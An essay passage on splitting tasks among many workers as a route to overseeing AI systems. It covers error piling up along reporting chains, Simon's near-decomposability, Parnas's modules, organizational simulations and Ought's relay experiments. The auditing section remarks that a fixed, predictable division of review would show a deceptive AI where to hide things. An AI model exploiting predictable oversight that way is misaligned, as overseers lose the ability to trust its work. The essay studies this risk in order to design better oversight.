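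### Going around the chain

Downs thought that senior officials needed ways to bypass the levels between themselves and the work. Such channels duplicate the job of the official reports, but without them senior officials can't tell how distorted those reports are. At NASA, a direct line from the engineers to the launch director might have been enough.

Team theory includes a version of this, which Garicano and Prat call management by exception. Everyone works alone until someone sees a signal on a list of abnormal ones, and then the whole team meets to share what it knows. Because the meeting takes up everyone's time, the team has to decide which signals justify it. This would deal with the flood if "damp ground" were on the list. It helps less if the danger is visible only when two normal-looking reports are combined. An open line to the top would also let the gripping but mistaken messages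 that worried Wentworth reach it more directly.

Telling more people about a problem doesn't always help. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes security weaknesses at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in the 1990s. The four highest ranks of the department in charge had grown from 10 layers and 56 executives to 18 layers and 143 executives. Warnings about the laboratory had still spread widely in Washington, but it was hard to find anyone who could be held responsible. According to the Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People*, layers of appointees across the US cabinet departments increased from 17 under Kennedy to 71 under Trump. No single message passes through all 71 layers, so it would be wrong to use that number in Williamson's formula.

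An overseer can also inspect the work directly. In the transit tree, the person at the top could choose ten of the 81 bottom answers at random and check them against the original records. If eight of the 81 were wrong, this check would catch at least one about two-thirds of the time. If only one were wrong, the check would catch it 12 percent of the time. Random inspection can therefore reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single fatal mistake. Checking the answers that most influenced the decision would improve the odds. Calvo and Wellisz's result suggests that workers who might cut corners shouldn't know in advance which answers the overseer will check.

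### Several channels at once

Giving the same job to several people can guard against both slanted and mistaken reports. Wolitzky explains how a reader might get the truth from two experts who both have an interest in misleading. The reader acts on the reports if they match, and otherwise does something both experts dislike. Neither expert then gains by lying if each expects the other to be honest. The threat works only if the reader has such an action available and would be willing to take it.

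For honest mistakes, the benefit comes from voting. If three channels are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, at least two of them are right 97.2 percent of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If people take a majority vote at each of six handovers, the chance that a message gets through without an error at any stage rises from 53 percent to 84 percent. Ought's votes among several judges rely on the same reasoning.

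The timing of the votes matters a lot. Suppose an organization instead runs three separate chains of six handovers and compares the messages only at the end. Each message has a 53 percent chance of arriving intact, so at least two of the three arrive intact only 55 percent of the time. The extra chains hardly help because mistakes pile up before anyone compares the messages. If the messages disagreed, the overseer would at least know to check the original.

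Shared errors reduce or eliminate the gain. Suppose each channel is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but all three make half of their mistakes together. A majority is then right 94 percent of the time, and the chance of getting through six handovers without an error falls from 84 percent to about 70 percent. Even a hundred channels with the same proportion of shared mistakes couldn't raise it above 74 percent. If the channels make all their mistakes together, the chance is back to 53 percent, despite using three times as many channels.

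Copies of a model are bad at checking each other because they are alike, but the same likeness can make them good at working together. Garicano and Prat describe Prat's 2002 result that team members should be alike when their actions need to match and varied when one member's action can make up for another's. Two crews digging a tunnel from opposite ends are better off with the same slightly wrong map than with two different ones, because they will at least meet, but an inspector checking the tunnel's location needs a different map from theirs.

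## What makes a task divisible

A short report does no harm if its readers don't need what it leaves out. What they need depends on the task. A baker can work without knowing about the ovens in another town, but someone planning a tram line needs to know about the ground under it. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave the best-known account of why tasks differ in this way. Other researchers have since explored parts of his account with computer programs, simulated organizations and data on real firms.

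### The two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning both men, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable unit, ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch. He has 111 units to assemble (100 + 10 + 1), but a phone call undoes only the unit he is working on.

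Suppose the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing each time either man adds a piece. Hora completes nine out of ten units without interruption. Tempus has to add 1,000 pieces in a row, which he manages about 44 times in a million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. His shortcut roughly doubles the true figure. If *p* is the chance of a call, the average number of pieces a man has to add before he gets *n* in a row is

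((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1) / *p*

This gives about 2.3 million pieces for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's units, or about 1,170 for Hora's whole watch. The ratio is about 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

Simon thought the same was true of solving problems, where a partial result recognizable as progress plays the role of a stable subassembly. His example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500.

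Both examples assume that someone has already found the pieces. Hora had designed his watch so that its units would hold together, and the story leaves out how long that took him. Tempus couldn't have caught up by stopping after every tenth part, because his ten parts would still have fallen apart. Likewise, ten burglars could take one dial each, but on a safe that doesn't click, each of them could try all 100 settings and learn nothing. The person at the top of a question tree has to find subquestions whose answers a worker can check without knowing the other answers.

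### Strong ties and weak ties

To explain near-decomposability, Simon described a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A table can show how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles for every degree of difference between them. With invented numbers for two rooms, A and B, it might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
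|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are small or zero. Suppose the numbers are hourly rates, and cubicle A1 starts at 30 degrees and the other three at 10. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 19.7 degrees, while room B has warmed only to 10.3. After a week, all four are within half a degree of 15.

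Simon concluded that each part of a system like this behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only through totals or averages in the long run. Three hours after the start, one thermometer per room is enough to predict next week's temperatures.

If a question has this structure, workers can safely work separately for a while and then exchange short summaries, because the next level needs only an average. Division fails when a detail inside one part matters to a detail inside another. Simon noticed this in drawings of faces. Most people start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the details of each. This hierarchy can include how the eyes relate to the mouth and how the pupil relates to the eyelid, but not how the eyelid relates to the corner of the mouth. Untrained artists tend to lose that last kind of relation, which is also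 the kind that was lost in the case of the flooded tunnel.

It is harder to say how many tasks have this structure. Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature because forms with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve. He also raised the possibility that people mostly notice the systems that divide neatly and fail to understand the rest. The same bias could affect evidence from organizations. Companies sell what they have learned to make in pieces, so a survey of successful companies would make hard problems look more divisible than they are.

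In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, Paul Cilliers called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. For example, doubling the rain might not affect a tunnel until the water reaches the pumps.

The word "weak" is also ambiguous. Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, distinguish three ways an interaction can be strong: one part has a large effect on another, it has the effect quickly, or it affects many other parts. The flooding is weak by two of these measures, because it involves one route and one tunnel and may take years to appear, but its effect is large. A manager who counted conversations between the geologists and the route planners would conclude that the two groups could work separately.

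### What two teams need to tell each other

A small calculation shows how much communication a link requires. Suppose one team decides how large a tram depot should be and another decides how many trams to run. More trams need a bigger depot, and a bigger depot makes it worth running more trams. In suitable units, the best depot size *x* and the best number of trams *y* are

*x* = 1 + *cy*
*y* = 1 + *cx*

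where *c* is the strength of the link. Solving the two equations gives 1/(1 − *c*) for both. A team that ignores the other chooses 1, which falls short of the best value by the fraction *c*. If the teams exchange results and recalculate, they fall short by *c*², and after *k* exchanges by *c*^(*k* + 1).

When *c* is 0.1, teams working alone fall 10 percent short, and a single exchange reduces this to 1 percent. When *c* is 0.6, they start 60 percent short and are still slightly more than 1 percent short after eight exchanges. If each exchange is a new set of questions in a tree, getting within 1 percent takes one extra round when *c* is 0.1 and nine when *c* is 0.6.

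Exchanging corrections can also make errors worse. When two people adjust Wentworth's fridge, a full round of corrections makes a small error about 1.75 times larger, so it would be better for one person to set both controls. But if the depot affects the trams and the trams don't affect the depot, one message is enough, however strong the link is, because the depot team can finish first and report its result.

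Weak links add up when there are many of them. Suppose seven teams each depend on all six of the others with *c* = 0.1. A team that works alone is then 60 percent short, the same as in the strongly linked pair. With eleven such teams, no number of exchanges is enough. A person who splits a question could correctly judge the link between every pair of pieces to be minor and still get a poor result.

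All of this assumes that the teams know *c*, which makes division look easier than it usually is. Suppose the true value is 0.6 but both teams believe it is 0.5. Their exchanges settle at 2 instead of 2.5, and they stay 20 percent short. Nothing looks wrong, because the numbers have stopped changing and the teams agree. If the depot team doesn't know about the link, it never asks how many trams there will be, and it wouldn't change its answer if someone told it.

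To measure a link between two parts, someone has to change one and see what happens to the other. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs to test and 1,140 groups of three. Most organizations can't test all of these, so they rely on experience with similar plans, which works well when they are building their fifth tram line but badly when they are building their first.

### Two ways to divide one program

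The strength of the links between parts of a task depends on where people divide it as well as on the task itself. David Parnas, a computer scientist, showed this with a program that indexes titles. Given the title "Old Tram Depot", the program also produces "Tram Depot Old" and "Depot Old Tram", then lists every version of every title alphabetically. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing this program into modules, meaning pieces of work that different people could be responsible for.

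One way to divide the program is by the steps of the work. One module reads the titles, another makes the rotated versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. The other way is to divide it so that each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only one module depends on how the computer stores the titles, and the others call it to get any letter they need.

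Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change, then worked out how much of the program they would have to rewrite each time:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by steps | Modules affected when divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the titles in memory | All | One |
| Packing characters in fours | All | One |
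| Using an index of rotated titles instead of storing them | Three | One |
| Sorting everything in advance | At least two | One |

The two programs perform the same task and could be identical once assembled, but the divisions differ in what the people working on one module have to know about another. In the division by steps, every group depends on the exact layout of the stored titles, so the groups have to design it together before they can work separately. In the division by hidden decisions, they only need to agree on a few simple requests, such as "give me the third letter of the second word", so they can start working alone much sooner.

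Small experiments suggested that most programmers would have chosen the division by steps. It resembles a flowchart, and programmers learn to start with one. A person with 15 minutes to split a question would probably split it by steps too. Parnas's result is a reason to ask instead which judgments are likely to change, and to keep everything that depends on each of them in a single piece. In the transit plan, the route is likely to change, so one worker would assess each route together with the ground along it, and would have a good chance of noticing the flooding.

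Parnas was an expert on dividing programs, and his example was a small one that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He had also worked out both divisions before he compared them. Even so, he later decided that an interface in his better version was slightly wrong. It specified the order of the rotated titles, which other modules didn't need to know, and this ruled out some useful ways of writing the program.

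### The cost of keeping everyone informed

If people can't find a division with few links, they can let everyone talk to everyone. Fred Brooks, who had managed a very large software project at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* why this soon becomes expensive. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, *n* workers have

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs to coordinate. Three workers need three times as much of this as two, and four need six times as much. Each new worker also has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan, and the workers can't divide that learning among themselves.

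Under this formula, the 121 workers in the transit tree would have 7,260 pairs to coordinate. The tree has only 120 links, because each worker except the one at the top reports to exactly one person. Whether the other 7,140 pairs need to talk depends on the task. If only one pair in a thousand does, the tree leaves out about seven necessary conversations, and nobody knows which ones.

Copies of a model share the same training, but each copy still has to read about the particular project. If each of the 121 workers spent five of its 15 minutes reading background on the city and the two designs, that would take about ten of their thirty total hours. Skipping the background would save that time, but the workers would lose most of their ability to notice that something is missing.

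Brooks at first thought that programmers should all see each other's work, and he criticized Parnas's idea of hiding decisions. Twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. His reversal is good evidence for hiding decisions when building software, where the programmers of one module rarely benefit from knowing how another works inside. Hiding a decision from other workers can help, but an overseer still has to judge whether the decision was a good one.

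### Cutting too finely

People rarely know the best division, so it matters what happens when they get it wrong. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated organizations that face 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions form five groups of six, with many links inside each group and a few between groups. Each decision has a score between 0 and 1 that depends on that decision and the ones linked to it, and the organization's performance is the average of these scores.

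The simulated managers have no information about the five groups. They divide the decisions equally among teams. In each period, every team considers reversing one of its decisions and does so if that would raise its own score. Random decisions score about 0.5 on average. After 100 periods, organizations with five teams reached 0.680, and those with a single team reached 0.663. With 30 teams, one for each decision, performance fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and stopped improving after about ten periods.

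A single team is slow because it tries only one change per period, but it takes all the links into account. Given 1,000 periods, it scored 0.685. Thirty teams try 30 changes at once, but each improves its own score while disrupting the others, which then do the same. Getting the number of teams slightly wrong did little harm, since three or six did about as well as five, but ten or more did significantly worse.

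Dividing too finely was less harmful when organizations improved only by copying. In this version, an organization could replace one of its modules with a competitor's better-scoring one, but its teams never tried changes of their own. Small modules were an advantage because copying a large one brings bad decisions along with good ones. This resembles a tree in which many workers answer the same small question and someone keeps the best answer. When teams both copied and made their own changes, dividing too finely again did more harm than dividing too coarsely. Each extra team lowered performance by 0.0075, and each missing team lowered it by 0.0059. The difference per team is small, but managers can have at most four teams too few and as many as 25 too many.

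A tree of 15-minute workers divides work very finely, so these results are a warning for factored generation. They apply less directly to factored evaluation, because reviewers who judge parts of a finished design don't change it and so can't set off an endless cycle of changes. They can still overlook the links between their parts. The simulated teams also always knew exactly how a change would affect their own score, which gave them a large advantage over real teams.

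Intel's Itanium processor is an example of the circling. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a news report on the project, which had up to 500 engineers and cost an estimated $5 billion. The designers divided the chip into modules, and separate groups worked on them without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When a manager first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, which kept growing as the engineers filled in the details. Senior managers then switched to a new manufacturing process that could shrink everything. After that, the engineers began adjusting modules to speed up slow signals, and one change would disrupt the work of several hundred other people.

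A single number from each group, updated weekly, would have revealed the first of Intel's two problems early, because the area of a chip is roughly the sum of the areas of its modules. No such number would have revealed the problem with the signals, because whether a signal arrives on time depends on what other modules are doing at that moment.

### Whether people can find the right division

Ethiraj and Levinthal point out that researchers have found the general problem of designing large interacting systems to be NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. But an organization or an overseer only needs a good division for its particular problem, and it may still be able to find one.

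In a second simulation in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), managers could redraw the departments by splitting one, merging two, or moving a decision from one to another, but they could compare only two departments at a time. Each run began with 100 organizations that had random structures. If the managers were good at finding the right structure, all 100 organizations would end up with it.

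When influence between departments ran only one way, the managers always found the correct structure, even if every decision in one department affected every decision in the next. When departments influenced each other weakly, about six different structures survived. When departments influenced each other strongly, the managers never found the correct structure and kept moving the same decisions back and forth, but they still performed better than organizations that kept a random structure.

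This fits the depot calculation, in which a one-way link needs only one message, and suggests that a link's direction deserves at least as much attention as its strength. In the paper's example, drug companies can usually discover a drug first and work out how to manufacture it later, but chip companies can't work this way because what they can manufacture limits what they should design. The transit plan is more like the chip, since the route and the tunnel affect each other.

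But the managers needed time and feedback. When the correct structure had a 5 percent chance of changing in each period, between 25 and 35 structures survived even in the easier cases. In organizations with 60 decisions and a 25 percent chance of change, managers who kept redrawing the departments did no better than managers who never redrew them. A person at the top of a question tree may have only one chance to divide a question, and no score to show whether the division was good.

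*Designing for Complexity*, a 2013 study, examined the activities and structures of American equipment manufacturers from 1993 to 2003. Companies with a larger number of interdependent tasks had more divisions, but they had fewer when the tasks were harder to separate into groups. The study warns that people may overstate the benefits of modular organization when tasks are hard to separate. Levels of hierarchy increased with both the number of interdependent tasks and the difficulty of separating them.

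When companies can't remove the links between tasks, they seem to put more managers above those tasks. The data show what companies did, not whether it worked. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hard problem only needs to be split into more pieces. These companies had money and strong reasons to divide their work well, yet they divided it less where tasks were hard to divide.

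Another way to handle a link is to let one person report to two managers. *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, published in 2018, used a simulation to compare workers with one boss, several bosses, or no direct boss in organizations whose tasks are nearly decomposable. Earlier studies of real companies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether such arrangements help. In a question tree, a geologist who answered to both the tunnel branch and the route branch would have a reason to mention the flooding to each, so a few double links might repair a division with little extra effort. But someone has to know which worker needs the second boss, which is nearly the same as knowing where the hidden link is.

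### Four tests

A task is more likely to be divisible if it meets four conditions: the pieces affect each other only weakly, in total as well as pair by pair; a short summary of each piece is enough for the people who combine them; people know the interface between the pieces before the work starts; and someone can easily test the assembled whole. Testing the whole matters because people rarely know all the links between pieces, and a test can reveal those they missed. A task can fail one condition and still be divisible if it does well on the others. In particular, a final test that is easy to run makes up for many poor divisions, since people can try again.

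| Task | Weak effects between pieces | Short summary is enough | Interface known in advance | Cheap test of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an assembly line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing honest accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Auditing for fraud | No | No | Partly | No |
| Checking a written proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a proof | No | Once someone has stated the steps | No | Yes |
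| Designing a new product | No | For some quantities | Rarely | No |
| Assessing intelligence | No | No | Partly | No |

An assembly line easily meets the conditions for dividing a task. A worker who fits doors needs to know nothing about the engine, and "door fitted" is a complete report. The drawings state in advance how far each part may differ from its intended size, so the designer can allow for the combined error. If ten parts in a row may each be up to 0.1 millimeters too long, a 1-millimeter gap is enough. At the end, someone tests the assembled car by starting it. This works so well because engineers spent years designing the car and the line, and they didn't split that design work into 15-minute pieces. Assembly lines are therefore good evidence that workers can carry out a well-designed division, but they are poor evidence about how to find one.

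An audit is easier to divide when the auditors are looking for honest mistakes than when they are looking for fraud. If clerks make honest mistakes, one auditor can check invoices while another checks wages, and the total error is the sum of what they find. Accounting rules define in advance what counts as a mistake, and the bank can confirm the final balance. People committing fraud, however, can choose a scheme that crosses the divisions. Suppose a company records a $5 million sale to one firm and pays $5 million in consulting fees to another, and the same person owns both firms. The auditors of sales and expenses each find a contract and a payment, and the accounts balance even though the sale earned the company nothing. An overseer who suspects an AI system of hiding something has the same problem as an auditor looking for fraud, and a fixed, predictable division would show the system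 where to hide it.

In mathematics, checking a proof is easier to divide than finding one. A proof often relies on lemmas, smaller results that the author proves along the way. The rest of the proof depends on what a lemma states and not on how anyone proved it, so a lemma fully hides its details, as Parnas recommended. A hundred people could check one lemma each, and one more could check that the lemmas together imply the theorem. This may be why Wentworth was more hopeful about mathematics than about most other work. Someone looking for a new proof doesn't have the lemmas yet, and choosing them is often the hardest part. Even so, they can try thousands of divisions and discard the failures, because a complete proof is easy to check.

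Product design fails most of the tests while the product is new. The parts of Itanium strongly affected each other, and its engineers kept revising the interface between them and had no easy way to test the whole chip until they had designed most of it. A mature product can be much easier to divide. Companies buy processors and disk drives for personal computers in separate markets, and a drive maker can improve its drive without consulting processor makers. But those interfaces came out of years of earlier designs. An overseer most needs help when an AI system proposes something truly new, and at that stage probably nobody knows how to divide the design.

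Intelligence assessments are the hardest of these cases. Suppose analysts have to judge whether a country is about to attack its neighbor, and they start with odds of 1 to 10. They then receive two reports of a coming attack, each four times as likely to appear before a real attack as at another time. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 10, or a probability of about 62 percent. If both come from the same informant and the second adds nothing, the odds rise only to 4 to 10, or about 29 percent. Someone who sees only two short summaries that each read "a reliable source expects an attack" can't tell whether the reports are independent.

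Agencies can fix that problem by agreeing in advance that every report must identify its source. That rule wouldn't fix the next problem, which is that a troop movement is harmless if the army announced an exercise and alarming if it didn't. Nobody can list all such combinations beforehand, and the only full test of the assessment is to wait and see whether the attack comes. If the warning leads the neighbor to prepare and the attack never happens, even waiting may not show whether the analysts were right.

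## Experiments in which people solved problems in pieces

Between September and November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing short programs. The site checks a final answer immediately, so the puzzles passed at least one of the four tests of divisibility, which is that the complete solution is easy to check.

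One of these puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. For the number 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are more than 190 million, so a player needs a way to count them without listing them. Let *p*(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to write *n* using no number larger than *k*. Each sum either contains *k* or doesn't, so

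*p*(*n*, *k*) = *p*(*n*, *k* − 1) + *p*(*n* − *k*, *k*)

One player could find this rule and another could turn it into code without knowing why it is true. That is a good split, but someone has to find the rule within ten minutes or leave notes that help the next player find it.

### Ten minutes at a time

The first player saw only the problem, while later players also had a shared document of notes and a code editor. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the organizers expected the relay to be much slower. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in 48 hours of work.

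In a report from the time, Ought gave slightly different figures of 98 users and 281 attempts totaling about 47 hours. Either way, the average problem got about 70 minutes of work, less than one person would have needed for the hardest ones. Four solutions in 48 hours is 12 hours per solution, or 8 to 36 times as long as a person would need alone. That ratio exaggerates how slow the relay was, because it includes the time spent on the 36 unsolved problems, some of which players had dropped after a few turns.

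Players spent much of their time catching up. One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, the player needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes.

The cost of catching up rises steeply as it approaches the time limit. If a problem takes *T* minutes of useful work and each player spends *c* minutes reading, the chain needs

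*T* / (10 − *c*)

turns. A 60-minute problem takes 12 turns if players read for five minutes, 30 turns if they read for eight, and 120 if they read for nine and a half. If players who needed eight minutes to catch up had 30-minute turns, three of them could finish the problem.

The same player made the most progress when the notes included a next step. One problem about prime numbers required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began labeling their notes in square brackets and crossing out text so others could see what to skip. They spent some turns only tidying the document, and in at least one of those turns they wrote down the idea of reserving turns for tidying.

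### Two puzzles that went differently

Players did well on Prize Strings, a puzzle about school attendance. A pupil loses a prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row, and the player has to count the possible 30-day attendance records that let a pupil keep the prize. In three attempts, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

The parts of this puzzle need to share little information. A program can work through the month one day at a time, tracking only whether the pupil has been late and whether the current run of absences is zero, one or two days long. These combine into six cases, so the program passes only six numbers from one day to the next. The puzzle also includes the answer for a four-day period, 43, so any player can check the program in seconds.

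The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers without solving it. The puzzle is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. A program that builds the numbers digit by digit has to track the last digit and which digits have already appeared, which allows up to 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 combinations. One line of the players' code marked the first digit as unused, so the program would record 9876543210 as having no nine.

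The bug was still there when the last player finished. The organizers thought ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large and complex program, but a small test might have exposed it. Only one ten-digit number fits the rules, 9876543210, because the digits have to descend from nine to zero. A player who ran the faulty program for ten-digit numbers alone should have got a count of zero instead of one.

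Ought named three strategies that seemed helpful: using tests for parts of a problem, spending some of each turn preparing for the next player, and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start and which needed more detail.

The count of four solutions also leaves out some progress. After 13 attempts on the puzzle A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Seven people made significant progress on another, Empty Chairs, without finishing it. This is an encouraging sign that people can build on strangers' work, but it is less encouraging for oversight, where an almost correct program may be hard to tell from a correct one.

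### What Wentworth heard and what Shah predicted

Wentworth said the relay confirmed what he had seen in companies. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, people kept repeating work, and little progress accumulated. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought, but wasn't sure, that turns lasted about five minutes. He concluded that the players had "utterly failed" to split the problems well, and he thought the official write-up basically matched this account.

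The relay experiment matches Wentworth's recollection only in part. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his co-author Owain Evans reported ten-minute turns and gave Prize Strings as an example of players building on each other's work. They thought relay was probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players, but when they asked whether their results showed it to be much less efficient, they answered "Not really". They hadn't rigorously compared the two, and players might have improved with practice. Wentworth also remembered hearing in the summer of 2019 that the experiment was still to come, but the relay had ended months earlier, so he may have confused it with another experiment.

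If one player did keep solving whole problems alone, uneven skill may explain that just as well as bad splitting does. Ought found that players' ability to solve Project Euler problems varied greatly, and that some couldn't have solved the problems even without dividing them. Players also needed several attempts to learn how to make small contributions that helped the next person, but the average player had fewer than three turns. When the earlier players were strangers, it was hard to be confident that their code had no bugs.

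The relay also differs from factored cognition in that its players could all see the whole problem and worked in a line, so one person's mistake could affect everyone who came later. It provides little evidence about whether people working in a tree would have done better.

Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one candidate problem, about cubes, would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him. He estimated over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. By the formula above, a fiftyfold slowdown means each player does only 12 seconds of useful work in ten minutes. Shah expected the relay would never solve the problem unless it included an expert who could solve it in one turn. But he knew he might be failing to imagine clever strategies that players would develop over time.

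Shah's reason was that explaining things is difficult, even between two copies of the same person when only one knows the answer. He thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable. He could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four, working out the answer and explaining the method to later players, who would write the code. This is close to the story Wentworth heard. Shah predicted the main difficulty, but the published results don't include a time for the cubes problem, so nobody knows whether his factor of 50 was right.

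### From a line to a tree

Ought also tested trees of subquestions. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using software called Mosaic that showed each person one subquestion at a time.

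A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, so participants finished only a few questions. At 90 seconds per turn, ten minutes is about seven turns, and two hours of combined work is 80. If Ought meant two hours on the clock, with several people working at once, the work took more than 80 turns.

Some of this overhead came from organizing the work. Participants needed to agree on whether someone with time left over should use it or give it back. Ought had planned to have a person assign the work, but this was so difficult that it used software instead. Still, Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer the questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest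 part.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants who had full background information and no time limit. Oracles answered the subquestions that people could clearly have split further, and the other participants worked on the ones where this was uncertain. Such an experiment can show whether the uncertain subquestions can be split, but not how much work it would take to solve the whole problem in pieces.

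Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because it had found, after a few experiments, that producing an answer to any interesting task in pieces required an extremely large tree of subproblems. Oracles could replace most of the tree, and an opponent could choose which branches to expand by looking for a place where the decomposition failed. But an experiment with such an opponent was already close to factored evaluation.

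Another reason was that when a model is trained to copy a person's demonstration but can't do so exactly, the demonstration doesn't show which of the model's mistakes matter, while a choice between two answers can.

Neither reason means the problems couldn't be split. Large trees were a serious obstacle for volunteers with an hour to spare, but they would matter less if software did the repeated steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a prototype that stored people's answers and reused them. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After that, it could evaluate every other expression without help.

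The lambda calculus is an ideal case because a few fixed rules cover every expression in it, whereas two reading questions rarely need exactly the same steps. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break estimation questions like the one about the frog's cells into steps. Its steps matched people's only 15 percent of the time.

### Paid crowds

Researchers who study crowdsourcing have tried dividing more open-ended tasks. They often hire people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where workers do small jobs, such as labeling an image, for a few cents each. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge, a system that combines such jobs to complete a larger task. One worker splits the task, others do the pieces, and others merge the results.

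One worker wrote an outline with about five headings for an encyclopedia article about New York City. For each heading, several workers each contributed one fact, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The system then joined the paragraphs. The researchers made five articles this way, which took an average of 36 jobs and cost an average of $3.26 each. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone.

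Fifteen new workers rated each article on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the solo articles 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city scored 3.95. The group articles were also longer, at 658 words compared with 393, and varied less in quality.

Dividing a piece of writing doesn't always make it worse, but the comparison doesn't show that dividing it makes people think better. A person may put little effort into a whole article for $3, while nine cents is good pay in that market for finding one fact. In another trial, workers shared the work of filling in a table comparing cars for $3.70, and the researchers couldn't find anyone to do it alone, even for more money. An article about a city is also easy to divide, since a paragraph about the subway barely depends on one about the city's history.

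Writing the outline was the riskiest step because a single worker did it and a bad outline spoiled the rest of the article. The researchers therefore collected 20 outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and had 20 people each build a new one from parts of three originals. Judges comparing a merged outline with an original chose the merged one 61 percent of the time. Seven originals won no more than 35 percent of their comparisons, and every merged outline won more than that. A question tree could protect its splits in the same way, using four turns for each split instead of one.

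For their hardest test, the researchers had workers write a news story about a *Science* paper on how social influence affects which songs become popular. They first gave workers the paper and asked for its most important point, but this was too much for one job. They got better results by giving workers the paper's abstract, with the abstract and opening of another story as an example. Two professional journalists helped plan how to divide the work, and some parts of the plan took several attempts. The story required 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100.

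The paper's first author and a journalist were among those who scored the results, and both were fairly impressed. On a seven-point scale, the openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. But none of them mentioned an important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed this too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission. Even so, an editor who saw only the workers' text could not have noticed the omission.

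In CrowdForge, as in the relay, people had to take over work from strangers. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down* (2015), tested small steps without such handoffs. Each of their 110 participants did one kind of task both whole and in pieces. Some added up ten items on a receipt, others sorted seven lines of numbers, and the rest transcribed about 30 seconds of audio. In the divided version of the receipt task, participants saw one item at a time and added it to a running total.

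Working in pieces took longer overall, by about 42 seconds for the receipt, but participants made fewer mistakes on all three tasks, and 77 percent preferred it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results left people with less to keep in their heads. The tasks were simple, and the researchers had already chosen a good way to split them. The results suggest that small steps do little harm in themselves, and that more of the trouble in the relay came from finding the steps and handing them over.

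### When the plan has to change

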